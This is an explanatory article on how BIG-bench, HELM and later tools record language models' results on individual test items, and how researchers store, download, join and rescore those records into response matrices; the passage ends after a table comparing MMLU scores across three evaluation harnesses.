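# Item-level results from large AI benchmark suites: what BIG-bench, HELM and their successors record, and how the records are reused

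## What a benchmark average leaves out

An item-level result records one language model's attempt at one test question. Companies and researchers test these models on thousands of questions but usually publish only the average scores. BIG-bench and HELM, two large collections of tests from 2022, also published records of individual answers. Other researchers have since used those records to find faulty questions, shorten tests, predict where models will fail and compare models.

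### Suites, tasks, items and runs

A suite is a collection of tests run under one framework. Each test is a task, and each question in a task is an item. HELM calls a task a scenario and an item an instance, and many writers use "benchmark" for both a single task and a whole suite.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced HELM, gives an example from the anatomy section of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The item asks for the word for the body's ability to keep its normal state, and offers anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. The evaluator places some solved questions before this one, sends the whole text (the prompt) to the model and gets back a completion, in this case the letter D. The model scores 1 because D is homeostasis, the correct answer, and would have scored 0 for any other letter.

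A run is one model tested on one task under fixed settings. The settings are part of the definition because they can change the result greatly. Liang and colleagues tested OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the HellaSwag task in two ways. OPT reached 79.1% accuracy when they put each answer choice in a separate prompt with no solved examples, but only 30.2%, close to guessing, when they listed the choices together after five solved examples.

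*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks an evaluation into three steps: select the items, score the model on each one, and aggregate the scores into a single number. If the evaluator selects every item, scores each as 0 or 1 and takes the mean, the outcome is ordinary accuracy:

accuracy = items answered correctly ÷ items asked

The third step discards the results for individual items. Liang and colleagues print an illustrative accuracy of 0.571 for the anatomy task, but readers can't tell from that number whether the model knew the word "homeostasis". An evaluator can keep the result for each item in a response matrix, a table with models as rows, items as columns and a score in each cell.

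### Why researchers built BIG-bench and HELM

Contributors from the research community supplied the tasks in BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, on subjects that include linguistics, childhood development, physics, social bias and software development. *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (Synced, 2022), a press account of the launch, counts 204 tasks. Another news account, *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, says the suite includes tasks that people do well and that the best models of the time did not. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the suite's records, quotes BIG-bench's aim of probing language models and extrapolating what future ones will be able to do.

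HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, came from Stanford University and addressed a different problem, which was that developers weren't testing their models on the same tasks. Liang and colleagues chose 16 core tasks and found that earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of them. The original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. A response matrix of those earlier results would be mostly empty. The HELM team ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tasks with the same style of prompt, which raised coverage to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining tests.

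Liang and colleagues began HELM by listing the uses and qualities they wanted to test, so that any gaps in coverage would be visible. They describe BIG-bench and similar suites, by contrast, as collections of datasets, each with one customary measure, usually accuracy. For HELM's core tasks, they measured accuracy and six other things, including robustness to typing errors, fairness and toxicity, wherever they could. They covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of task and measure. This gives a fuller picture of a model than accuracy alone, but each measure is still averaged over a whole run, so the seven averages don't show how the model did on individual items.

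### Two models with the same average

A small invented example shows how much can go missing. Four models, A to D, answer six items.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |

A and B would tie on a leaderboard because each gets four of the six items right. In the matrix, they disagree on four items, since A fails items 5 and 6 and B fails items 3 and 4. This is the most that two models with that score can disagree. Their averages would be the same if they had both failed the same two items. There are fifteen ways to get four of six items right, all with the same average.

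The columns are informative too. All four models solve item 1, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Item 5 is odd because the weakest model, C, solves it and the strongest, D, does not.

*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) studied entries to the Animal-AI competition, a contest for AI agents, and reported that agents with the same average score can succeed and fail on very different items.

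### The case against publishing only averages

The best-known statement of the problem is *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science* by Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023). They accept that averages are useful for a quick look and a simple comparison, but object to giving readers only averages, especially where a failure could do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

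Their main example is a system that sorts photographs of faces into male and female and gets 90% right. The system is Face++, from a Chinese company, and the result comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products on the faces of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Face++ had an error rate of 34.5% for darker-skinned women, but only 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 0.7% for darker-skinned men, the lowest of any group. A breakdown by skin type alone would have hidden this, because it gives error rates of 4.7% for lighter faces and 16.5% for darker ones, which suggests a problem with dark skin in general. Buolamwini and Gebru could find the pattern only because they had a result for every face, along with labels for gender and skin type. *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up, found that all three companies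 released new versions within seven months of the audit, with the largest improvement for darker-skinned women.

HELM's results contain a similar case for language models. When asked to spot toxic comments, OPT was about equally accurate on those that mention Black people (51.3%) and those that mention White people (50.8%). When HELM counted an item as correct only if the model also got it right after small changes such as typos, accuracy fell to 8.8% on the first group and 24.3% on the second.

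An average also depends on which items the evaluator chose. Burnell and colleagues point out that the face system's accuracy would be higher on a test set of only light-skinned faces, although the system itself would be the same. Face++ scored 90.0% overall and 95.3% on the lighter faces, so its error rate would fall by more than half. Adience, a face collection that researchers were already using, is skewed in this direction, with lighter-skinned people making up 86.2% of it. If Face++ kept the same accuracy on each skin type, it would score about 93.7% on a set with that mix. The effect is larger in the invented matrix, where removing items 5 and 6 makes A beat B by 4/4 to 2/4, and removing items 3 and 4 instead makes B beat A by the same margin.

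An average also depends on how its parts are weighted. BIG-bench's leaderboard combined more than 200 unlike tasks into one overall score, in which, as Burnell and colleagues note, a task on understanding sports counts as much as one on causal reasoning. Few people would choose those weights on purpose. Suppose that items 1 to 4 in the matrix form an arithmetic task and items 5 and 6 a sports task. In an average over items, A and B tie behind D. In an average of the same answers over tasks, A gets 50% (all of the arithmetic, none of the sports), while B and D tie for first place at 75%. Neither average is neutral, because the first gives more weight to longer tasks and the second gives more weight to each item in a short task. A reader who has only the final score cannot calculate the other average.

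Burnell and colleagues add cases in which individual results changed how a good average was interpreted. One vision system was excellent at recognising ships and horses in photographs, but researchers found that it relied on the background and on watermarks that named the source of the picture. In another study, an AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, but it missed several cancers that all six had caught, and the researchers could not easily explain why. A hospital deciding whether to use such a system alone or alongside its doctors needs to know about those missed cancers.

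### Four guidelines and their costs

The article proposes four guidelines for researchers and organisations:

1. Report performance in detail wherever possible, broken down by the features of the problem that affect it or plausibly might. Explain any decision about how to average, and describe the analyses that explored the system's performance.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and annotate the items so that others can do detailed analyses.
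3. Release every recorded result for each system on each item: success or failure, response time, a partial or full trace of what the system did, and so on.
4. Release information about each test item, including its labels and annotated features.

Burnell and colleagues concede that this takes work. Deciding which features are worth annotating takes time and expertise, and the annotation itself is laborious. For *Gender Shades*, three annotators labelled 1,270 faces for gender and skin type, and a surgical dermatologist then settled the skin types. Detailed results also need more space than a conference paper allows, though authors can put them in a supplement or online.

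Detailed analysis also risks finding false patterns, because it divides the data into small groups whose scores vary by chance. If a model is right 70% of the time on every kind of item, and 400 items are divided into forty groups of ten, on average about two groups will score 40% or lower by chance alone. A researcher looking for weaknesses will find them there. With a hundred items in each group, this would almost never happen. Burnell and colleagues recommend using large and varied sets of items, correcting statistically for the number of comparisons, and deciding in advance which features matter. These precautions are sensible but hard to apply to old tests, whose size and labels are already fixed.

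Of the work the four guidelines involve, annotation and careful analysis take the most effort. To follow the third guideline, evaluators only have to release what they have already recorded. Burnell and colleagues argue that this is worth doing even when nobody has annotated anything, since other researchers can work out the features themselves if they have access to the test items. This makes the third guideline the easiest of the four to defend, though Burnell and colleagues accept exceptions, such as results that would expose private data.

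### How rarely researchers release their results

Burnell and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of papers in top AI venues fully report their evaluation results. The finding comes from *State of the Art* (2018), Gundersen and Kjensmo's survey of 400 papers from the IJCAI and AAAI conferences between 2013 and 2016, 325 of which reported empirical work. Gundersen and Kjensmo recorded whether each paper shared its results, meaning the output of the experiment, such as the classes or decisions the program produced. About half of the papers shared some kind of data, but hardly any shared output.

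The 4% figure therefore describes AI research in general, from well before BIG-bench and HELM, and is a poor guide to how people report tests of language models today. However, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a 2026 position paper, complains that evaluators still routinely discard item-level data once they have computed the averages.

When researchers don't release item-level results, the reasons are mostly about incentives. They get little credit for cleaning, documenting and maintaining a set of results. According to Burnell and colleagues, many also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish the next discovery before they do. A developer whose system has an embarrassing weakness may well lose by publishing the evidence, at least in the short run, so their article is too optimistic in calling detailed reporting a "win-win" for developers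 and the wider community in most areas of AI. The article's own remedies reflect this risk. It suggests that conferences change their reporting rules, that funders make release a condition of their grants, and that results get identifiers so that other researchers can cite them.

Burnell and colleagues single out HELM as proof that a large project can release results on individual items, because the project did so for a variety of models across the whole suite. HELM's developers, Liang and colleagues, published every raw prompt and completion from their 4,939 runs, along with the software that produced them.

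## What BIG-bench and HELM store for each item

HELM publishes eight files per run, containing the test items, settings, prompts, completions and scores. BIG-bench stores average scores for dozens of models on hundreds of tasks. It also stores results on individual items, which researchers have used for far fewer models. Anyone can build a response matrix from HELM's files, but whether BIG-bench's records allow this depends on the model and on how the task works.

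### One arithmetic problem, from dataset to score

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. One of them, shown in Hugging Face's dataset viewer, is about a typist called Jared, who types 47 words per minute at first and 52 after some lessons. The task is to find the average of his three speeds if he gains another 5 words per minute. The third speed is 57, so the answer is (47 + 52 + 57) ÷ 3 = 52. In HELM's original study, Liang and colleagues report that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 52.1% of the GSM8K problems and text-davinci-002 solved 35.0%, while no other model solved more than 16%.

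The *Code Structure* page of HELM's documentation describes how the harness (the software that runs the tests) handles an item. The page has a notice that it may be out of date, but its terms match the names of the files HELM published in 2024.

A program for the task first downloads the dataset and turns each problem into an item. Each item has an input, here the question about Jared, and one or more references, which are possible answers. A tag marks the correct one. A multiple-choice item has a reference for each option, but Jared's problem needs only one. HELM also gives the item an ID and saves the input, references and ID in a file called instances.

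HELM then turns the item into a prompt, a step called adaptation. The file of definitions that Stanford publishes with the results lists 24 settings for this step. Some determine the prompt's wording, such as the instructions at the top, the number of solved examples, and labels like "Question:" and "Answer:". Others control the model's reply, such as the temperature (the randomness in word choice), the maximum length, and the stop sequences (strings that end the reply when they appear). HELM saves the settings in run_spec.

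Next, HELM sends the prompt to the model and receives a completion. For a problem like Jared's, the completion usually contains some working and then a number. HELM stores both the request and the response in scenario_state.

Finally, HELM scores the completion. One of its metrics compares only the final number with the reference, so a completion that ends in 52 scores 1 even if the working is nonsense. HELM writes each item's scores to per_instance_stats and their averages over the run to stats.

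### Why the output is worth keeping

The Hugging Face record of Jared's problem comes from a different harness, lighteval, and includes one model's answer, 34. The model may have averaged 47, 52 and 5, which gives 34.67, instead of using the new speed of 57 as the third number. The answer suggests this mistake, which a score of 0 alone would not, and the model's full working would probably confirm it or rule it out.

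Stored outputs also let other researchers check the scoring. If the correct answer is 52 and a model ends its solution with "the average is 52, up from 47", a metric that uses only the last number would compare 47 with the reference and mark the answer wrong. A correct answer can also be marked wrong because it is missing from the references, since HELM doesn't require people who add a task to list every possible correct answer. Anyone who has the outputs can find these cases and rescore them without paying for a new run.

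A model can fail an item for reasons that have little to do with the question. HELM's metrics for each item include the number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), whether HELM had to shorten the prompt, and why the model stopped writing. If a model reached the maximum length halfway through its working, its score of 0 is weak evidence about its ability to do arithmetic. A researcher can filter out such items or count them separately.

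### The eight files of a run

In 2024 HELM published a list of the eight files for a GSM8K run of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. All of them are in JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read.

| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| run_spec | 1.6 KB | Settings: the task, the model, the prompt format and the metrics |
| scenario | 255 bytes | A short description of the task |
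| instances | 760 KB | The text, references and ID of each item |
| scenario_state | 24 MB | Every prompt and completion, with token probabilities where available |
| per_instance_stats | 5.8 MB | Every metric for each item |
| stats | 21 KB | Averages over the run |
| display_requests | 3.6 MB | The prompts, for display on HELM's website |
| display_predictions | 802 KB | The model's answers and main scores, for display on the website |

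The whole run takes up about 35 MB. The averages take up 21 KB, less than a thousandth of the total, and they are that large because stats covers many metrics besides accuracy.

HELM's *Tutorial* describes the scenario file as specifying the items used, but the file does not contain their text. It is only 255 bytes, which is shorter than the question about Jared alone. Researchers can find the text in instances or scenario_state.

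In the listing, the five files that the tutorial gives as the output of a run (run_spec, scenario, scenario_state, per_instance_stats and stats) all date from 00:24 on 28 July 2024. The instances file and the two display files date from 14:06 on 30 July, because HELM makes them later, when it prepares results for the website. A researcher who runs the harness locally and skips this step may not have these three files, but nothing important is missing, since scenario_state already contains the items, prompts and completions.

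For most purposes, per_instance_stats is enough to fill in a response matrix. The researcher picks one metric and reads its value for each model and item. To study why models fail, the researcher also needs the text, and the display files are a convenient source because they are much smaller than scenario_state.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log probability of a whole completion is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

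log P(completion) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Two models may both answer 52, one with a probability of 95% and the other with 40%. They have the same accuracy on the item, but the probabilities give researchers some idea of how sure each model was. HELM uses them to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a run has these probabilities for each token, HELM stores them in scenario_state.

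Not every run appears to have details for each token. HELM also published a listing for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained further to follow instructions. Its scenario_state is only 5.6 MB, compared with 24 MB for the original version. Most likely, the larger file has these details and the smaller one does not. Longer text probably doesn't explain the difference, since the display files are almost the same size in the two runs. The prompts take up 3.5 MB and 3.6 MB, and the answers 685 KB and 802 KB. HELM often depends on a model's provider for the token details, so anyone planning to study confidence should open a few of these files before downloading thousands.

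### Altered copies and repeated trials

To measure robustness, HELM tests a model on altered copies of an item. In the documentation's example, the harness replaces each space in the question with five spaces. It doesn't change the references or the solved examples, and it keeps the original item in the test. Each copy has only one change because the software doesn't support several at once.

Each altered copy of an item keeps the original's ID and gets a label describing the change, so the two can be compared directly. Liang and colleagues found that TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, scored 72.6% on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but 38.9% when they counted only its worst result across the versions of each item. With the item-level records, a researcher can find out which questions account for the drop and whether typos or some other change caused it.

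Trials also produce repeated records. The solved examples in the prompt can affect the answer, so HELM can run the same items several times, with a different random set of examples each time, to measure how much the scores vary. Identifying a record therefore requires the item's ID, the alteration (if any) and the trial number. If the model answers Jared's problem with and without extra spaces in each of two trials, there will be four records. Treating each record as a separate item makes the test look larger than it is and gives extra weight to the problems with the most copies.

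### What the cap on items leaves out

HELM sometimes tests a model on only part of a dataset. The max_eval_instances setting limits the number of items in a run, and the tutorial sets it to 10 for a quick demonstration. HELM shuffles the items and takes the first ones up to the limit, so the sample is random. According to Stanford's definitions, the limit applies to all portions of the dataset, such as validation and test, combined.

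A large enough random sample is fine for estimating an average. If a model solves 70% of the items in a large dataset, its accuracy measured on a sample of n items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n), or about 14 percentage points for 10 items, 4.6 for 100 and 1.4 for 1,000.

The cap matters more for people who study individual items. If Jared's problem falls outside the sample, HELM has no prompt, completion or score for it, and the response matrix has no column for it. Researchers can't use the records to find a wrong reference answer in an item that no model received. All models also need to get the same sample, because two independent samples of 100 from a dataset of 1,000 would share only about ten items, leaving most of a joint matrix empty. The instances files for the two Gemma runs are both 760 KB, as expected if both models got the same problems, but a researcher would need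 to compare the IDs to be certain.

Another listing is from June 2024, when HELM ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on GSM8K in a batch labelled "canary", a common name for a small trial. The instances file is 75 KB and per_instance_stats is 575 KB, each about a tenth of the size of the corresponding file for Gemma, which suggests that the trial used roughly a tenth as many items. The stats file is still 20 KB, because an average takes up the same space however many items it covers. A researcher who looks only at the averages could easily mistake a trial like this for a full run.

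### The scale of the original study

Besides the 16 core tasks, Liang and colleagues used 26 others aimed at particular skills and risks. The 42 tasks and 30 models make 1,260 possible pairs, so the study's 4,939 runs average nearly four per pair. One reason is that a task can be split into several runs. The tutorial's example has separate runs for the anatomy and philosophy questions in MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Liang and colleagues also repeated some tasks with different kinds of prompt.

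The runs involved 17,431,479 queries and about 12.2 billion tokens, or around 3,500 queries per run and 700 tokens per query. The number of queries is a poor guide to the number of items, because one item can take several queries. When the harness puts each answer choice in a separate prompt, a four-choice question takes four queries. For tasks that involve ranking search results, the harness sends a separate query for each passage. Altered copies and repeated trials add more queries.

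Running HELM cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and took about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones. Few university groups could pay for this just to look for faulty questions, but they can download the results and pay only for disk space. The results also let them study models that developers have since withdrawn.

### Finding and downloading HELM's files

HELM keeps its raw results in crfm-helm-public, a public folder on Google's cloud storage. Anyone can download them without an account, but viewing the files in a web browser requires a Google login. The results are still public, although Stanford no longer plans to add new official evaluations, as systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* notes.

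HELM's *Downloading Raw Results* lists 13 projects, each with its own folder. Classic contains the original evaluation and its later updates, and others include Lite, MedHELM for medicine and HEIM for models that generate images. Most projects need a few hundred gigabytes, but the page lists Classic at more than 5 TB. An earlier version listed it at more than 1 TB and gave a different location for its folder, so a download script based on the old instructions may fail.

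Within a project, HELM sorts runs into batches and combines batches into numbered releases. The documentation calls a batch a "suite", although HELM as a whole is also a suite. For most projects, a researcher who wants a complete release has to download every batch listed in its summary file. A single batch may contain only the latest additions. For instance, a listing Stanford published in 2024 for the batch v1.7.0 has runs for only 13 models on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

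Each run has a folder whose name gives the task, some of the settings and the model. The v1.7.0 batch has two GSM8K folders for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B, and their names differ only in that one includes "stop=none", a setting for the stop sequences. A researcher who treats these two runs as two models will count the same model twice. The names leave out most of the settings, so it's safer to compare the run_spec files. These also record which company hosted the model, as several companies may offer the same one.

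Ecosyste.ms' *HELM Data Downloader* describes a free tool that fetches the files automatically. As of HELM release v0.4.0, the tool found 8,526 runs totaling more than 800 GB, or about 100 MB each. By default, it downloads scenario_state, instances and display_predictions for each run. Users can choose other files to save space, but the seven listed in the instructions don't include per_instance_stats. They can take the main scores from display_predictions instead.

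### BIG-bench's score records

Most of the BIG-bench results that researchers have reused are scores for whole tasks. Ye and colleagues collected them from the project's public repository. In their dataset, each record has five parts:

- the model family, such as GPT-3
- the number of parameters in the model
- the task
- the number of solved examples in the prompt, known as "shots"
- the model's score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

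One record printed as an illustration is for a GPT-3 model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 0.48 on the task strategy_qa when given no solved examples. The task's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about the same. The record corresponds to a single line in HELM's stats file and contains nothing on individual items.

After filtering, Ye and colleagues had 56,143 records for 51 models. The records cover 313 subtasks from 134 tasks, with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 solved examples in the prompt. One record for every combination of model, subtask and number of examples would make 51 × 313 × 5 = 79,815 records, so about 30% are missing. Gopher, a model family from DeepMind, has particularly few records.

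The number of models also makes the collection look more varied than it is. Ye and colleagues count each combination of family and size as a model, and three of their six families are versions of BIG-G, which Google built for research. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* describes BIG-G as based on LaMDA, Google's earlier conversation model. Two of the three versions, BIG-G T=0 and BIG-G T=1, differ only in temperature. At T=0 the model always picks the most likely next token, while at T=1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities. In HELM these would be two runs of one model under different settings.

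The filtering affects the results too. Ye and colleagues left out tasks with fewer than 100 items, reasonably, because averages over so few items are unreliable. They also removed tasks on which every model scored zero. This made sense for predicting scores from the other details in each record, which was their purpose, but it removed some of the hardest tasks. Anyone who uses the filtered records to judge how difficult BIG-bench was for the models of 2022 will therefore underestimate its difficulty.

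### BIG-bench's results on individual items

Results on single items exist for part of BIG-bench. Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, used them to study what makes a question hard for language models. They measured an item's difficulty as the share of models that got it wrong, which can't be calculated from whole-task scores.

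Moros-Daval and colleagues took their BIG-bench data from only two model families, BIG-G T=0 and BIG-G sparse, the latter of which uses only part of its network for each token. The models range from 2 million to 128 billion parameters, so the data are good for studying how performance on an item changes with model size. They are much less useful for comparing developers, because both families come from Google and there are no results for GPT-3 or Gopher. The HELM data cover eight multiple-choice tasks and include models from several companies, with between 350 million and 540 billion parameters. The two sources together provided about 25,000 items.

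The records cover a better range of tasks than of models. According to *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025), a 2024 study by Schellaert and colleagues predicted success on individual items from more than 100 BIG-bench tasks. They compared their predictions with the models' own confidence, so they must have had answer probabilities as well as a record of which answers were right.

How contributors built a task partly determines whether it can have comparable item-level records. BIG-bench's task list labels each task "json" or "programmatic". A JSON task is a file with a fixed list of questions and answers, so every model gets the same questions and each question can be a column in a response matrix. A researcher who finds a stored score can also look up the question. One JSON task is contextual_parametric_knowledge_conflicts, in which the model has to answer from a text that may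 contradict what it learned in training.

A programmatic task is code that questions the model and computes a score. In convinceme, one copy of a model tries to persuade other copies that a statement is true. The other copies read what the first one wrote, so two models never face quite the same test. A researcher could still give each statement its own column in a table of results, but a score there would reflect both how persuasive the model is and how easily it is persuaded. For tasks like this, the whole conversation is worth saving because nobody can reconstruct it from the task's files.

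Not all programmatic tasks are interactive. BIG-bench also labels context_definition_alignment programmatic, though it is a multiple-choice task about matching contexts with definitions. A task like this can give every model the same questions, which makes its results as easy to compare as those of a JSON task. The label doesn't show whether a task does this, so researchers have to read the code.

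### What each suite keeps

| | HELM | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores | In stats, for every run | In the task-level records; Ye and colleagues kept 56,143 for 51 models |
| Scores for single items | In per_instance_stats, for every item tested | For some models; Moros-Daval and colleagues used two BIG-G families |
| Questions and reference answers | In instances and scenario_state | In the task's file for JSON tasks; programmatic tasks may have no fixed list |
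| Prompts and full outputs | In scenario_state, with shorter versions in the display files | Not in the task-level records; a separate store covers some models |
| Probabilities | For each token, in some runs | Not in the task-level records; available for at least some single items |
| Settings | Full list in run_spec | Model family, size and number of solved examples in Ye and colleagues' dataset |
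| Altered copies of items | Yes, in runs that include them | No place for them in the task-level records |
| Main gaps | Items beyond the cap | Item-level results for many of the models, and about 30% of the possible task-level records |

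## Joining records from different sources

A researcher can build a response matrix from HELM's files alone. To cover more models or tests, they have to add records from other sources, which use different IDs, model names and scoring rules. The records below are invented to illustrate two such archives.

| Record | Archive | Item ID | Question | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | id40 | Jared's typing speeds | lark-2-0613 | 1 |
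| 2 | Second | 7 | Jared's typing speeds | Acme Lark 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Second | 7 | Jared's typing speeds | heron-7b | 1 |
| 4 | Second | 8 | Write a letter of complaint | heron-7b | 4 out of 5 |

In long form, each row holds one answer. According to the *Quick Start* guide for torch_measure, a Python library for this kind of data, a single command turns such records into a response matrix. The researcher first has to make the harder decisions about which records belong in the same column, which belong in the same row, and what number goes in each cell.

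### Matching items by content

Records 1 and 2 are about the same question, although their IDs differ. It is more dangerous when two archives use the same ID for different questions, because nothing in the joined table will look wrong. This can happen because some IDs only give an item's position in a list.

Comparing the text is safer. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for evaluation results and software that converts other formats into it. Its HELM converter adds the first correct reference to the prompt and runs the combined text through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a short code called a hash. Identical texts always get the same hash and different texts almost never share one, so a researcher can join the records whose hashes match.

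This test is strict because one extra space produces a different hash. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the prompts that three programs build from one MMLU question. Two prompts start with a line naming the subject, two put "Question:" before the question, and one puts "Choices:" before the options. Hashing the whole prompts would turn this one question into three items. Whole-prompt hashes are useful for checking whether two runs sent exactly the same text, but to join answers from different harnesses, a researcher should hash only the question and its correct answer.

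Scores reported under the same test name may also come from different sets of questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces each score through five levels: a family of tests, a composite that combines several tests, the individual benchmark, a split (a part of the benchmark) and a metric. In the paper's example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis.

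### Matching models and versions

Records 1 and 2 may describe the same model. Reuel and colleagues give a real example of one model that different sources call gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and OpenAI GPT-4. Their software maps such variants to a single identifier and keeps a list of aliases.

Unless different spellings of a model's name are merged, one model takes up several rows. In Batzner and colleagues' list of the 25 models with the most results, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" is seventh with 610 and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is eighth with 604. Together they would be second. Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears twice, with and without hyphens.

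It is also a mistake to merge records that should stay separate. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and if a paper gives only the name, readers can't tell which version was tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ReEval*, a joined matrix of HELM results, lists them separately, with average scores of 85.3% for the June version and 86.6% for the October one. It also has two rows for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averages 86.7% with Google's safety blocking turned off and 80.5% in the other row. Part of the gap may come from counting blocked replies as wrong answers, but the two rows may also cover different items. Either way, each row's label needs to include the model's name and any setting likely to change the answers.

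### Choosing a score and a scale

Many records contain several scores for one answer. The researcher has to pick one, and the converters do this automatically. For HELM, Batzner and colleagues' software uses the exact-match score if there is one. Otherwise, it computes a score by comparing the completion with the correct references. The resulting score may therefore differ from HELM's own on tasks where HELM's main metric isn't exact match.

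Their converter for lm-eval-harness, a widely used evaluation tool from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, is riskier. If it finds no numerical score for an answer, it writes 0 and marks the answer incorrect. The result looks exactly like a real failure, so anyone using these files should check suspicious zeros against the original log.

The scores also need a common scale. Stanford AIMS Lab, a research group that studies how to measure AI systems, defines three kinds of cell in a response matrix. A cell can be 0 or 1, a number in between (for partial credit, say), or missing. Record 4 doesn't fit, because its score is a grade of 4 out of 5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BiGGen-Bench* page describes a real test graded from 1 to 5. One way to convert such grades is

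cell = (grade − lowest grade) ÷ (highest grade − lowest grade)

which makes record 4 equal to (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.75. Another is to set a pass mark, which is necessary for statistical methods that accept only right and wrong answers. The pass mark matters a great deal for middling work. A grade of 3 becomes 1 if the pass mark is 3 and 0 if it is 4.

For some scores, lower is better. A researcher has to subtract a toxicity score from 1, for example, before joining it with accuracy. LLMail-Inject, a set of attacks on AI agents that handle email, records whether each attack succeeded, so a recorded success is a failure for the agent.

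Published averages may use yet another scale. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a Hugging Face forum user reports a score of 18.61% for Llama 2 7B on MMLU-Pro, where the leaderboard gave 9.57%. Correcting for guessing would explain the difference. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing earns about 10%, and (18.61 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 9.57%. A researcher who checks a joined matrix against a leaderboard may find a similar difference even when every cell is correct.

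### Repeated runs and empty cells

When a model has more than one record for the same item, the researcher can keep one, average them, or give each run its own row. If a model solves an item in three of five runs, the average is 0.6, a majority vote gives 1, and keeping only the first run gives 0 or 1 by chance. Of these three, averaging keeps the most information if the runs had the same settings. If some runs allowed long answers and others cut them off, the average doesn't measure the model's performance under either setting.

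Every Eval Ever leaves users to choose between conflicting results. Each run gets its own identifier, and the database keeps both results when two runs conflict. The software warns contributors about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. Under the project's rules, maintainers don't edit or delete accepted records. They mark incorrect records as superseded or retracted, and anyone who builds a results matrix has to filter these out.

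When a model never received an item, its cell for that item should be left blank, not filled with a zero. Stanford AIMS Lab's ReEval matrix has 183 models and 84,327 items, but only 37% of its cells contain an answer. A model that received 37% of the items and solved 80% of those would appear to score below 30% if the blanks counted as failures.

The four invented records now make a small matrix:

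| Model | Typing speeds | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Lark 2 | 0.5 | (blank) |
| heron-7b | 1 | 0.75 |

The 0.5 is valid only if lark-2-0613 and Acme Lark 2 are the same model and averaging is the right way to combine their results. If the names refer to different versions, the matrix needs another row, and the two cells are 1 and 0.

### How a scoring rule changes a cell

A cell can change even when the model, the question and the model's output probabilities all stay the same. Hugging Face illustrates this with a multiple-choice question for which the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", which isn't one of the options. Suppose that the correct answer is C and that the model gives these probabilities for its next token:

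| Zygote | C | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

MMLU's original code compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. C, the correct answer, has the highest probability, so the cell is 1. HELM has the model generate its most likely output and compares that with the correct letter. The model generates "Zygote", so the cell is 0.

The early 2023 version of lm-eval-harness used a third rule. It compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it, so the result depended on the wording of all four options.

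That rule tends to favor short answers, because longer answers usually have lower probabilities. Suppose option A has a total log probability of −6 over 3 tokens and option C has −9 over 6 tokens. A has the higher total, but C has the higher average per token (−1.5 compared with −2). The harness can report accuracy with and without a correction for length. *Score gap in arc challenge*, a discussion on Hugging Face, includes a rerun of one model on a set of science questions, with an accuracy of 62.0% without the correction and 64.9% with it.

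### One test, three harnesses

Over a whole test, these rules can change which model comes first. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face ran the test with all three programs. These are five of its eight models:

| Model | HELM | Original code | lm-eval-harness, early 2023 |
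|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

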